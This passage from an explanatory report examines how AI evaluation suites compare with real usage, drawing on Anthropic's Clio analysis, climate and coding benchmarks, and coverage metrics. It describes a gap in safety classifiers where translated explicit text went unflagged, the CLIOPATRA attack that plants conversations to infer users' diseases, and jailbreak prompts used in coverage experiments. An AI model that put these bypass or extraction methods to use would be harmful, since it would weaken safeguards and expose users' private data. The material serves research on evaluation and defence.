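Reviewers also checked summaries of 200 real conversations, half of them flagged by Anthropic's safety tools, and judged 96 per cent accurate. The main fault was that summaries of long conversations on several topics left out some of the user's requests. In a separate check of 5,904 cluster assignments, about 3 per cent of conversations did not clearly belong in their assigned cluster.

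For the privacy audit, a model rated text from 1, which identifies an individual, to 5, which identifies nobody. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, about 10 per cent of the raw text scored 1 or 2, compared with about 1.5 per cent after the summary step. No cluster description scored below 4. The model correctly classified 98 per cent of 1,237 test examples, but those examples did not include deliberate attempts to defeat Clio.

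### Claude.ai, public collections and different languages

Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on a million conversations from October 2024 on the Free and Pro versions of Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website. Web and mobile app development was the largest category, with 10.4 per cent of conversations according to figures reproduced by Willison, followed by content creation with 9.2 per cent and academic research and writing with 7.2 per cent. The ten largest categories made up about 61 per cent, so a test suite that covered all ten would leave out more than a third of conversations. Smaller clusters included dream interpretation, traffic modelling and requests for Claude to run a fantasy role-playing game.

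The same analysis of two public collections gave different results. WildChat consists of conversations with people who accepted free access to OpenAI models, and it includes many requests to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a website where people compare models, and more of its users test what a model can or will do. One of its large clusters is titled "Generate extreme sexual, hateful, and abusive content". Coding made up 15 to 25 per cent of conversations in all three datasets.

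Some of these differences may come from the models and websites involved, so neither Claude.ai nor WildChat is a standard for other products. But the differences can mislead researchers who use a public collection as a substitute for company data. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a 2026 pilot in which outside researchers wrote questions for the system to answer about each conversation and tried them on WildChat first. Some questions that worked on WildChat sorted Claude conversations into misleading categories.

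The topics users raise also vary with language. In a sample of about 2.3 million conversations, Tamkin and colleagues compared each language's share of a cluster with its share of the whole sample. Discussions of ageing populations and elderly care were more common than expected in Japanese and Chinese, and anime and manga projects were also more common outside English. Translating an English test suite into Japanese would test Claude's command of Japanese, but the tests would still cover the topics that English-speaking users raise.

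### Conversations that safety classifiers misjudged

Anthropic uses classifiers, which are models trained to label text, to flag conversations that may break its rules. To check them, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate 500,000 conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were. They compared the average rating in each cluster with the share of conversations the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The clusters where the two measures disagreed were the useful ones for checking the classifiers.

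Some clusters had low concern ratings but many flags. The classifiers flagged requests from people who wanted help with their own CVs, probably because a CV is full of personal information and the rules prohibit tracking people. They also flagged programming questions related to security and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures.

Other clusters had high ratings but too few flags. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged 60 per cent of conversations in a cluster about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31 per cent in one about unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes. Claude may still have refused the requests in conversations that were not flagged.

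Clio grouped conversations by what users were doing, which led a classifier's developers to discover that translation was a weak point. They could have missed this if they had kept testing the classifier only with direct requests for explicit text. Tamkin and colleagues treated Claude's ratings as correct, and these agreed fairly well with human ratings of 200 conversations (a rank correlation of 0.84). However, this comparison can't reveal mistakes that Claude and the human raters both made.

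A test that grades one conversation at a time can't detect misuse that is visible only across many conversations. Clio found one such case, a large cluster of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but investigators found that the accounts were working together and removed them.

Anthropic also ran Clio after its October 2024 release of a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer. Staff had tried to anticipate the risks before the release but expected to have missed some. They used Clio's clusters to refine the safety measures. The paper does not list what they found, so it is hard to tell how much the pre-release tests missed.

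### Uses that Clio leaves out

The published results exclude businesses on Team and Enterprise plans and everyone who reaches Claude through the API, which other companies use to connect their programs to Claude. Those companies write their own system prompts and build their own products, so a map of Claude.ai conversations is a poor guide to how people use a customer-service bot built on the same model. Anthropic has run Clio on some API traffic for safety investigations, but only a few authorised staff see the results.

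Rare uses can disappear too, because Clio drops clusters below a minimum size, which Anthropic does not publish. If the minimum were 50 conversations in a sample of a million, any use rarer than 1 in 20,000 would be missing, though a service with a million conversations a day could have nearly 50 of them daily. Even a use above the minimum may not get its own cluster. A few unusual conversations add little to the total that k-means minimises, so the algorithm can usually reduce that total more by splitting a crowded region than by giving them their own cluster.

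Privacy conflicts with coverage because the minimum group size that hides five people with an unusual illness also hides five people planning an attack. For safety investigations, Anthropic therefore switches off this minimum and the final privacy check, and lets authorised staff trace results back to accounts. Tamkin and colleagues still consider Clio unsuitable for finding a single case of extreme misuse, because it finds patterns across many conversations.

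Summaries also remove distinctions that a test may need. One person may ask for the maximum dose of a painkiller because a parent has back pain, and another because they are thinking of suicide. If the second person only hints at the reason, both summaries could read "asked about medication dosage". Clio also assigns each conversation to only one cluster, although Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) estimates that about 10 per cent of Claude.ai conversations span several topics.

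An analyst can recover some of these distinctions by adding facets. For example, a facet for the longest pause in a session could have shown how often Claude Code users returned after an hour, which is when the idle-session bug occurred.

### Private information that still leaks

These restrictions do not make the output completely private. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked their own copy of Clio, acting as an outsider who can add conversations to the sample. They targeted 100 invented medical conversations placed among 1,000 real ones from WildChat. When the copy ran on Claude models, an attacker who knew a patient's age, gender and one symptom identified the disease in 39 per cent of cases, compared with 22 per cent for guessing from the same facts. With Qwen models, for which Anthropic had not designed Clio's prompts, the attack succeeded in 81 per cent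 of cases.

Larger samples gave more protection. In another experiment with Claude models, the attacker knew five symptoms and answered only when the output revealed a disease. The attacker answered for 26 per cent of targets in a sample of 1,000 conversations, 8 per cent in 10,000 and 2 per cent in 100,000. The last figure is imprecise because it represents about two conversations, but all the attacker's answers at that size were correct. Anthropic's usual samples are even larger, and nobody has published a test of the attack on Anthropic's own system.

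The study also casts doubt on the privacy audit. Across four families of models, Annamalai and colleagues gave a model acting as Clio's privacy auditor 163 cluster descriptions that had leaked a user's disease. It rated none of them a violation, often on the grounds that age, gender and a medical condition were too general to identify anyone.

Anthropic's appendix addresses planted conversations, though it does not name the study. The company publishes the sampling dates of its own studies only afterwards, so an attacker would not know when to act. The planted conversations would also have to be included in the random sample, form a large enough cluster and pass human review. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult for the likely reward. Annamalai and colleagues argue that an attacker could plant more conversations to offset the sampling, and could make the resulting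 description look harmless to a reviewer.

Anthropic also gave specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the clusters it was about to publish. They failed, although they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. This is good evidence that users cannot be identified from those clusters, but it does not settle the dispute, because Anthropic had already drawn the samples and the specialists could not have planted anything in them.

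In response to the Imperial College finding, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially, which will hide more of the rare uses. Differential privacy adds a calculated amount of random noise so that one conversation has little effect on the output. It made the attack much less reliable in Annamalai and colleagues' tests, but the system that provides it also covers fewer topics.

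### How Anthropic used Clio in 2025 and 2026

In February 2025 Clio became the basis of the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on AI at work. Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) reports that Anthropic took about a million conversations from seven days and kept only those about work. The resulting shares describe only work conversations with Claude, so they would be the wrong weights for a test suite meant to represent all of its users.

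Anthropic has also used the clusters to create new data. Staff quoted by Willison said they hired people and used models to write data on the topics Clio found, so that they could make Claude refuse less without using the conversations themselves. The same approach works for writing tests. According to *Clio*, an entry in an online index to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, usage clusters informed 3,170 of the 3,600 tasks in an evaluation of which tasks the model prefers. Tests written this way have realistic topics, but they may lack the spelling mistakes, missing context and long histories of real conversations.

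Researchers are also analysing more agentic use. Anthropic studied about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, using what it calls a privacy-preserving analysis. In the 2026 pilot, the evaluation organisation METR designed its own study of about 250,000 Claude Code conversations, while teams at Stanford and Oxford each studied about 250,000 from Claude.ai. The Stanford team found that more than half of conversations involved work that affects other people or is hard to undo, which a map of topics alone would not have shown.

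The outside teams never saw the conversations, and Anthropic reviewed every cluster before sharing it. In each study it removed or edited fewer than 5 per cent of the clusters, including those that described how users had got around its safeguards. This is a reasonable precaution, but someone designing a stress test would particularly want to see those clusters.

According to the appendix, cluster sizes should not be used to measure how common something is. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and the system may merge small ones that have little in common. Descriptions can also exaggerate harm, because the prompts favour clear descriptions of harmful behaviour. If a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will name one even when nothing went wrong. The 2024 accuracy figures apply only to topic facets, so they do not support claims about how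 Claude behaved or how users felt.

Anthropic recommends using classifiers with fixed categories to measure how common a use is, and clusters to examine what each category contains. OpenAI's published research on ChatGPT use relies on fixed categories, with up to 333 labels per classifier, as Annamalai and colleagues describe. Fixed labels make it easier to compare one month with the next, but a use that nobody anticipated has no label of its own.

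## Comparing benchmark questions with users' questions

A team that knows what people use a model for can label its test questions with the same categories and see where each category's share differs. Outside researchers can make the same comparison if they accept a public collection of conversations as a substitute for company logs. Liu, Xie and Jiang (2026) compared users' questions about the climate with those in a benchmark in *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change*. They recorded the topic, what each user wanted to do, and what sort of answer would suit.

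### Climate questions in a benchmark and in real use

Liu and colleagues compared users' questions about climate change with questions from ClimaQA, a benchmark that tests climate science at graduate level. They took 1,706 opening messages from WildChat and 1,331 from LMSYS-Chat-1M, after a model had filtered out conversations unrelated to climate change. They added 3,033 questions that members of the French public had asked ClimateQ&A, a system built to answer climate questions. Language models wrote the ClimaQA questions from textbooks, and experts annotated 540 of the 3,083 in the study.

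To create the topic labels, a model suggested up to three topics for every text, which produced 10,730 different labels across eleven datasets. A model then merged labels with nearly the same meaning, and the researchers refined the results by hand into 25 topics. They also drew up lists of intents (what the user is trying to do, such as look up a fact or get advice) and forms (the suitable kind of answer, such as a single value or a list). GPT-5-mini gave each question up to three labels of each type, in order of relevance. If it chose three, their weights were 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6.

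One user, for example, asked whether nuclear power could be sustainable when its waste is so hard to manage. This question is labeled "energy transition", "causal reasoning" and "short paragraph". One ClimaQA item is a sentence about organic compounds in the atmosphere with a word missing, and it is labeled "atmospheric science", "fact lookup" and "single value".

The two sets of questions differed widely in all three respects:

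| | More common in ClimaQA | More common among users | Largest gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Atmospheric science and climate processes | Climate policy and finance, energy transition | about 63 |
| Intent | Looking up a fact | General advice, practical writing | about 40 |
| Form | Single values, brief statements, multiple choice | Paragraphs, lists | about 37 |

ClimaQA had almost no questions about policy or the energy transition. When Liu and colleagues looked only at questions about atmospheric science, the gaps in intent and form remained. Adding multiple-choice questions about climate policy would therefore close the gap in topics but not the gaps in intent and form.

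Liu and colleagues draw conclusions about climate benchmarks in general, but ClimaQA is the only one they measured. Its writers may also have wanted to test scientific knowledge rather than imitate the public's questions. The findings about users are better supported, because the three collections had very similar topics despite coming from different services. Users' intents varied more between services. People used the general assistants more for writing, while about a third of ClimateQ&A questions called for causal reasoning and about a quarter for a fact. A benchmark that suited one of these services would therefore suit another less well.

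The labels are fairly reliable. On a sample of 150 texts, the overlap between the model's labels and human annotators' labels averaged 0.71 for topic, 0.74 for intent and 0.78 for form, where 1 means identical labels. That check used broad categories rather than the 25 detailed topics. Errors of this size could hide or create small differences but are unlikely to explain a 63-point gap.

Benchmark writers prefer factual and multiple-choice questions partly because a request for advice or a draft report has no single right answer, and reference answers are hard to obtain in large numbers. Liu and colleagues therefore looked for existing expert text on the topics users asked about. They used the latest full assessment report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research. The topics of its 18,889 paragraphs scored between 0.82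 and 0.88 for similarity to those of the three user collections and of questions from Reddit, on a scale where 1 means identical proportions.

The report's scope probably explains the match. One volume covers physical science, another covers impacts and adaptation, and a third covers ways of limiting climate change, including policy and energy. ClimaQA's textbook questions are mostly about physical science. However, the report gives public awareness and communication much less space than Reddit users do. The match is also only in topics, so a test based on the report could still consist of thousands of multiple-choice questions.

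Benchmark questions may also differ from users' questions in writing style. Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*, had models rewrite three benchmarks in the styles of 1,200 invented people, who differed in traits such as occupation, interests, age and education. They discarded rewrites that had lost information needed for the answer, and used a Standard American English version as a control. The change in a single model's score varied by 15 to 80 per cent across groups of personas, and most styles lowered scores. But models produced these styles, so the experiment does not show how often real users write in ways that cause errors.

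### Six common uses and their benchmarks

In *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, Miller and Tang (2025) checked whether well-known benchmarks cover the main things people do with language models. They began with work tasks that ChatGPT could make much quicker, as identified in a study of more than 18,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations. They sorted these tasks by hand into six uses, then checked the list against Anthropic data that linked more than four million Claude.ai prompts to occupational tasks. The 100 most common tasks in that data accounted for just over half of the prompts, and each of these tasks fitted at least one of the six uses.

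Next, they collected the benchmarks that seven AI companies cited when releasing models, and judged how closely each resembled real use. The percentages below show the share of use in those 100 tasks that involved each category. They add up to more than 100% because one task can involve several categories.

| Use | Share | Most suitable benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Technical assistance | 65.1% | WebDev Arena |
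| Reviewing work | 58.9% | None |
| Generating text or ideas | 25.5% | Creative-writing section of Chatbot Arena |
| Finding information | 16.6% | SimpleQA |
| Summarising | 16.6% | MRCR |
| Structuring data | 4.0% | None |

The companies' benchmarks covered only technical assistance, finding information and summarising. Miller and Tang found the creative-writing test and another called WritingBench in a wider search. They found no widely used benchmark for reviewing work, such as checking a student's mathematics or the tone of an email. They also found none for structuring data, such as converting a list of references from one citation style to another.

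The 58.9 per cent figure probably overstates the gap in reviewing work, because Miller and Tang count correcting errors in existing software as both technical assistance and reviewing work, and coding benchmarks already test it. Reviewing essays, emails and plans is a better example of work the benchmarks left out. A benchmark may also cover only part of a use. MRCR, for example, checks whether a model can retrieve planted information from a long text, which is only part of writing a good summary. The search for benchmarks dates from 2025, so newer ones may have filled some of the gaps.

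### Measuring the difference with one number

Total variation distance summarises how far a test suite's mix of questions is from the usage distribution. If p(i) is the share of traffic that belongs to kind i and q(i) is its share of the tests, the distance is

½ Σᵢ |p(i) − q(i)|.

The distance is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when no kind of question appears in both sets. In the earlier invented example, everyday advice, writing help and hazardous chemistry made up 60, 30 and 10 per cent of traffic but 10, 10 and 80 per cent of the tests. The differences are 50, 20 and 70 points, which add up to 140. The distance is half of that, or 0.70 as a proportion. To match traffic, the team would have to replace 70 of every 100 tests with tests of another kind.

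The distance also limits the error in an unweighted failure rate. If the model fails on each kind of question as often in the tests as in traffic, the error can't exceed the distance multiplied by the gap between the highest and lowest failure rates. In the example, those rates were 8 and 1 per cent, so the limit is 0.70 × 7, or 4.9 percentage points. The actual error was 3.7 points.

Liu and colleagues measured cosine similarity instead, which treats each set of shares as an arrow and compares their directions. This measure depends mostly on the most common kinds. Suppose one kind makes up half of traffic, 50 others make up 1 per cent each, and a suite tests only the largest. Half of traffic then has no tests, and the total variation distance is 0.50, but the cosine similarity is 0.99. A similarity of 0.88 between the IPCC report and Reddit therefore does not mean that 88 per cent of the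 paragraphs are on the right topics.

Their results still give a minimum for the total variation distance. If ClimaQA's share of questions on one topic is 63 percentage points too high, its shares on the other topics must be too low by a total of at least 63 points, so the distance for topics is at least 0.63. By the same reasoning, the distance is at least about 0.40 for intents and 0.37 for forms.

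### Estimating how much traffic nobody has seen

Total variation distance covers only the kinds on a team's list. A sample of traffic will usually miss some rare kinds, and a suite based on that sample will probably miss them too. In *The population frequencies of species*, Good (1953) published a way to estimate how much is missing, and credited the formula to Alan Turing. The Good-Turing estimate of the share of traffic that belongs to unseen kinds is

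f₁/n,

where n is the number of conversations in the sample and f₁ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once. If 300 kinds appear once in 10,000 conversations, about 3 per cent of traffic belongs to kinds that the team has not yet seen.

This works because any conversation in the sample can be treated as a new one that arrived after the other 9,999. For 300 of the 10,000 conversations, none of the others is of the same kind, so a new conversation has about a 3 per cent chance of being of an unseen kind.

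The formula estimates the unseen share of traffic, not the number of unseen kinds of conversation. The unseen 3 per cent might consist of 300 kinds that each occur once in 10,000 conversations, or 30,000 kinds that each occur once in a million. A team could write tests for 300 kinds, but not realistically for 30,000. In either case, a service with a million conversations a day would have 30,000 a day that belong to unseen kinds.

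Ecologists use the same estimate to judge how many of a forest's insects belong to species a survey has missed. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied it to fuzzing, a method of testing software with large numbers of automatically generated inputs. He treated each input as an animal and each kind of program behaviour as a species. He checked estimates of this type by running a fuzzer on six open-source programs for a combined 8.2 months. The estimates were reasonably accurate and improved as the number of inputs grew. Böhme also cites a proof that the mean squared error of the Good-Turing estimate is less than 1/n, so the typical error for 10,000 conversations is less than one percentage point.

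Böhme also uses the estimate as an upper limit on the chance that the next input will reveal an error, if none has done so yet. That limit is less useful for a representative sample of conversations, because if 10,000 of them show no failures, the 3/n rule already puts the failure rate below 0.03 per cent. The estimate is more useful for measuring test coverage. If a team writes tests for every kind in its sample, f₁/n estimates the share of traffic that belongs to kinds without tests.

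The estimate assumes that the probability of each kind of question stays roughly the same, so it does not account for uses that a new feature introduces. It also applies only to the product whose traffic the team samples.

### How grouping changes both measures

A team can get very different results from the same conversations depending on how finely it divides them. In the running example, suppose one analyst groups everyday advice and hazardous chemistry together as "questions", while another splits chemistry into household safety (9 per cent of traffic) and weapons (1 per cent). All the chemistry tests concern weapons, so only the second analyst would see that household safety has no tests.

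| Kinds | Shares of traffic | Shares of tests | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, writing | 70, 30 | 90, 10 | 0.20 |
| Advice, writing, chemistry | 60, 30, 10 | 10, 10, 80 | 0.70 |
| Advice, writing, household safety, weapons | 60, 30, 9, 1 | 10, 10, 0, 80 | 0.79 |

Merging two kinds of question can lower the distance, because a surplus in one may cancel a shortage in the other, but it can never raise it. A developer could therefore report a low figure by using broad categories. With very fine categories, chance alone makes the suite look unlike traffic. If traffic is spread evenly over 1,000 kinds and a team draws 1,000 tests at random from it, some kinds will appear several times and more than a third will not appear. The distance will be about 0.37, even though the team sampled correctly.

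The Good-Turing estimate changes even more. If the kinds are 25 broad topics, every topic will probably appear many times in 10,000 conversations, so the estimate will be zero. If each exact wording counts as a separate kind, nearly every conversation will be the only one of its kind, so the estimate will be close to 100 per cent. The figure of 3 per cent means little unless the team also explains how it grouped the requests.

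The choice of software can greatly change the number of topics. Liu and colleagues merged the same 10,730 topic labels in six ways and ended with anywhere from 170 to 722 topics. The six runs used different combinations of models, and some searched for similar labels by name alone while others also used a short explanation of each label. The study's main comparisons were broadly the same whether they used these merged lists or the final 25 topics, so the large mismatches don't depend on one way of grouping. The number of kinds that appear only once could be much less stable. Nobody can calculate it from the clusters Clio displays, because Clio discards the smallest ones.

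The most useful grouping puts requests together when the model is about equally likely to fail on them. If the model handles some requests in a category well but often gets others wrong, the team should split the category. The team should also keep the same categories when it compares two versions of a suite, because redrawing them can by itself reduce the distance.

### A coding benchmark based on usage records

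A company can use its usage records to decide which kinds of test to write. Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues (2026) did this in *DevBench* with Microsoft's internal records of more than a billion code completions. In code completion, a model suggests the next piece of code as a developer works, and the developer accepts, rejects or edits it.

Kumarappan and colleagues sampled 50,000 completions, split equally among six programming languages. They deliberately included many that developers had rejected or heavily edited. Three researchers labelled 3,000 of these by the situation and the type of failure, and grouped the labels into six kinds of task. They kept a kind only if it made up at least 5 per cent of poorly accepted completions in at least four languages and a short piece of code could contain everything needed to solve it. The kinds include using a library correctly, continuing a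 pattern and working from very little context.

To protect users' privacy, the benchmark contains no user code. Instead, three models from different companies wrote 2,052 examples of the six kinds of task. Kumarappan and colleagues removed 89 that failed automatic checks, 41 that closely resembled items in public benchmarks and 122 that human reviewers rejected, often for being too simple or tidy. The remaining 1,800 include 50 for each combination of language and kind of task. Hidden tests run the completed code to check whether it works.

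The best of nine models, GPT-5.5, passed 43.5 per cent of the time. The kinds of task come from a sample that favoured difficult cases, so this figure does not estimate how often developers receive working code. The selection can also miss faults that developers did not notice. If people regularly accept code with a subtle security hole, those completions look successful in the records. Requests that depend on a whole project are also missing, because they do not fit into a short example.

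DevBench uses real traffic to choose its subjects but not to set their proportions. Python and JavaScript together account for about 55 per cent of completions in real traffic and a third of the benchmark, so the total variation distance between the two language distributions is at least 0.22.

### Whether tests should match traffic

Liu and colleagues recommend designing benchmarks to match the observed shares of topics, intents and forms. Kumarappan and colleagues knew the share of each programming language in their records but gave every language the same number of tests, so that they could compare models in each one. C++ and C# each make up about 8 to 10 per cent of completions. A proportional benchmark of 1,800 tests would have included 144 to 180 tests for each, or at most 30 per kind of task, instead of 300 for each language.

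Common requests may also be so easy that they barely distinguish one model from another. If two models both answer 99 per cent of everyday questions correctly, each will fail about ten of another thousand such questions. A rare request may matter far more, as when one person in a thousand is in danger. Current traffic is also an imperfect guide to what people need, because users may stop asking for things that a model does badly.

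Without data on how often users make each kind of request, an overall score depends on weights that may suit nobody. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were almost tied on DevBench, at 43.5 and 43.3 per cent, when all six kinds of task counted equally. GPT-5.5 was much better at completing complex syntax (51.4 per cent against 32.4), while DeepSeek was much better at inferring the purpose of code (55.5 against 37.6) and continuing patterns (60.4 against 48.8). If syntax made up half of a company's requests and the other five kinds a tenth each, GPT-5.5 would lead by about 47 to 39. If purpose and patterns made up 30 per cent each and the other four kinds a tenth each, DeepSeek would lead by about 49 to 43. These mixes are hypothetical, but either could match some company's requests.

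A team that runs enough tests of each kind to measure that kind's failure rate can report both a total weighted by frequency and one that also accounts for severity. In the earlier release example, the candidate model failed more often on everyday advice (9 per cent instead of 8) and less often on hazardous chemistry (0.5 per cent instead of 1). The total weighted by frequency rose from 5.5 to 6.05 per cent. If a chemistry failure counts as 100 times as bad as any other, the severity-weighted total falls from 15.4 to 11.0.

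Reporting both totals shows the tradeoff. Here the candidate causes less total harm only if a chemistry failure is more than 12 times as bad as the others. People may disagree about whether it is, and traffic data cannot settle that. Keeping the totals separate at least stops this disagreement from affecting the estimate of how often users encounter failures.

Reweighting a benchmark's results to match real use requires a reasonable number of tests of every important kind. DevBench has enough for each of its six kinds of task, so Microsoft could reweight the results using its own records. ClimaQA has so few questions about climate policy and the energy transition that reweighting could not show how well a model answers them.

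## Measuring coverage from a model's internal activity

Comparing tests with traffic requires a list of categories, and a different list can change the result. Some researchers have tried to avoid this by measuring the model's internal activity. As a language model reads a prompt, it calculates a huge number of intermediate values, which differ from prompt to prompt. On this approach, a prompt extends coverage if it activates parts of the model that no earlier test activated, so a paraphrase that activates the same parts as an earlier test adds almost nothing.

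This method adapts code coverage to neural networks by recording a model's internal activity instead of which lines of code ran. Outside researchers can use it only on open models, because it requires access to the model's internals.

### Neuron coverage

A neural network consists of layers of units, or neurons, and each unit outputs a number called its activation. Neuron coverage is the share of units whose activation exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test. Suppose a network has 1,000 units and 300 exceed the threshold on the first test. If 280 exceed it on the second test, including 40 that did not on the first, coverage rises from 30 to 34 per cent.

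*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) traces the measure to DeepXplore, a 2017 system for testing neural networks. Most later work was on image classifiers. Researchers also proposed finer versions. One divides each unit's range of activation into intervals and counts how many the tests reach. Another, boundary coverage, identifies units whose activation goes outside the range seen on the training data.

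The threshold can greatly change the measured coverage. Ren and colleagues ran sets of 5,000 correctly classified texts through several models. At a threshold of 0.25, coverage of BERT, a small Google model from 2018, was already 100 per cent, so no further test could raise it. At 0.75, it was 83 per cent. For Llama 2, a larger model from Meta, coverage was 97 per cent at the lower threshold and 37 per cent at the higher one.

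High coverage is also weak evidence that a test suite is good. A unit that is active during one correct answer may contribute to a wrong answer on another prompt, just as a line of code can work with one input and fail with another. Ren and colleagues cite critical studies, the earliest from 2019, which found among other things that some coverage measures had little correlation with the quality of the model.

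### Jailbreak prompts and misspelled words

A useful coverage measure should rise more when a team adds tests that expose faults than when it adds harmless variations. Zhou, Li and colleagues checked whether coverage measures do this in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024). They started with 1,500 ordinary queries and added either 500 paraphrases or 500 jailbreak prompts, which wrap a harmful request in text designed to get round a model's safety training. They repeated this on four open models, the largest being Gemma 2 27B.

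The paraphrases raised neuron coverage by an average of 3.16 per cent in the models' attention layers, which combine information from different parts of a text. Harmful requests without any jailbreak text raised it by about 6 per cent, and the jailbreak prompts raised it by 15.23 per cent. In the MLP layers, which process each position in the text separately, even the jailbreak prompts added only 2.96 per cent. Replacing 500 of the ordinary queries with jailbreak prompts raised coverage by about 11 per cent in the attention layers but slightly lowered it in the MLP layers. A team could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the same change to its tests improved coverage, depending on which layers it measured.

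Another measure recorded which unit was most active in each layer and counted every new pattern. In the attention layers, adding 500 queries to a set of 1,500 raised the count by 33 per cent, whether the added queries were paraphrases or jailbreak prompts. Nearly every query therefore counted as new, which made the measure useless for spotting redundant tests.

The result for neuron coverage is more promising, but jailbreak prompts differ from ordinary queries in style as well as in their effect on the model. Zhou and colleagues point out that many use unusual templates, and coverage also rose in two models that had no safety training to bypass. The experiment included no harmless prompts in an equally unusual style, so it can't show whether coverage rose because the model failed or because the text was odd.

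Ren and colleagues did include such a control, though for a simpler kind of error. They made small changes to texts that a model had classified correctly, then separated the changes that caused an error from those that did not. In one example, changing "How" to "Htow" left the model's answer unchanged, while changing "medicine" to "medicwne" made it wrong. Across the models and measures, the error-causing texts added only 0.32 per cent more coverage than the harmless ones.

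In decoder-only models, the design behind most chat assistants, boundary coverage rose by 21.6 percentage points with harmless changes and 22.1 with error-causing ones. The largest difference was in the same models' neuron coverage at the 0.75 threshold, which rose by 1.9 points with harmless changes and 4.1 with error-causing ones. Apart from that case, nearly all the extra coverage came from adding new text, whether or not the model got it wrong. Jailbreak prompts may activate a model in ways that misspellings do not, but the study is a good reason to doubt that higher coverage means more faults found.

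The measures worked better for comparing variety. Ren and colleagues compared suites of real texts with suites made by slightly altering a small subset of those texts. Coverage ranked the suites correctly by variety in 26 of 33 combinations of model and measure on classification tasks. It correctly ranked suites that differed in size and number of classes in 30 of 33. A team could use coverage to notice that its 1,000 tests are only 100 scenarios, each worded ten ways.

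Coverage can also guide a search for new failures. When Ren and colleagues altered texts at random, 1,589 of 10,000 new texts caused errors. The number was 1,604 when they kept altering texts that had raised neuron coverage, and 2,045 when they combined three coverage measures. The combined search took about 265 seconds, but the paper gives no time for the random search, which might have found as many errors if run for the same amount of time.

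Even when neuron coverage reveals a real gap, a team can't tell from it which test to write. If a unit has never been active, the missing test could be about tax law, Portuguese grammar or something else.

### Sparse autoencoders

Single units are hard to interpret because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder separates this mixture into features that are easier to describe. It is a second network that researchers train on the activations of one layer of an existing model. For each token, it converts the layer's activations into a much longer list of features, then approximates the original activations from that list. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many features at once, so the autoencoder learns to represent each token with a few active features and the rest at or near zero.

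To label a feature, a language model reads passages in which the feature is highly active and writes a short description of what they have in common. One feature of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that Meta released in 2024, is labeled "Cooking time durations in recipe instructions".

In *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026) use these features, which they call concepts, to look for gaps in tests. Their method, Competency Gaps, measures how strongly a benchmark activates each concept and how well the model scores on questions where that concept is active. An autoencoder typically adds only a few per cent to the compute needed to run a model of this size.

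### How the method scores coverage and performance

The first step is to average a concept's activation over all the tokens in a question, which prevents long questions from dominating. The next is to add up these averages over every question in the benchmark. If A(c) is the sum for concept c, then

coverage(c) = A(c) / (mean of A over all concepts).

Suppose an autoencoder has only three concepts and a benchmark gives them sums of 6, 3 and 0. The mean is 3, and dividing each sum by it gives coverage of 2, 1 and 0. The first concept has twice the average coverage, the second has the average, and no question activates the third.

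Bohacek and colleagues measure a concept's coverage in a suite of benchmarks by averaging its coverage in each one, giving every benchmark equal weight regardless of size. They call a concept missing if this average is below e⁻⁵ (about 0.0067), so a missing concept may still appear in a few questions. For example, if its coverage is 0.06 in one of ten benchmarks and 0 in the other nine, the average is 0.006 and the concept counts as missing.

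The formula for performance is a weighted average of the model's scores:

performance(c) = Σᵢ m(i) s(c,i) / Σᵢ s(c,i).

Here m(i) is the model's score on question i, from 0 to 1, and s(c,i) is the average activation of concept c in that question. Suppose a concept has an activation of 0.8 in a question the model gets wrong and 0.2 in one it gets right. Its performance is 0.2 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.2, because most of its activation was in the question the model got wrong.

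A low score shows that a concept and wrong answers tend to occur together, but the concept may not be the cause. Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge that a concept found mainly in the hardest questions will score badly even if the model has no particular trouble with it.

### Concepts missing from ten benchmarks

The main experiment applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B and ten benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, factual accuracy and social bias. Coverage was very uneven across concepts. Football featured prominently among the best-covered concepts, one of which was for discussions of the English Premier League. The ten concepts with the lowest coverage included "The assistant should maintain professional boundaries when asked to roleplay" and one for discussing the user's own messages. Concepts about the assistant's instructions also had low coverage.

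The suite as a whole missed 314 concepts, less than 1 per cent of roughly 45,000. The missed concepts included regulatory classification and compliance, and the assistant explaining why it needs more information. A company that sells a customer-service assistant might well want to test for both.

These gaps are plausible, since none of the ten benchmarks consists of ordinary conversations with an assistant. But the calculation for these benchmarks uses only the text of the questions, so concepts about what an assistant says may have low coverage partly because they become active mostly while the model is replying.

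The best evidence for the coverage scores comes from two benchmarks outside the main ten. Bohacek and colleagues analysed both with Qwen3-4B, another small open model. In SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real Python software, compilation and computer security were among the least-covered concepts, and none of the benchmark's twelve software projects is a compiler or a security tool. In MMLU, the concepts for Cuba and for invasions or military conflict rarely appeared together, which suggested that the benchmark might have no questions about the Cuban Missile Crisis. A keyword search and manual review confirmed this, along with a similar gap for the Arab Spring.

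Anyone could check these three suspected gaps by looking at the benchmark itself. The paper doesn't report how many other suspected gaps were false alarms, so the examples show that the method can find real gaps, but not how often the gaps it suggests are real.

### Comparison with known weaknesses

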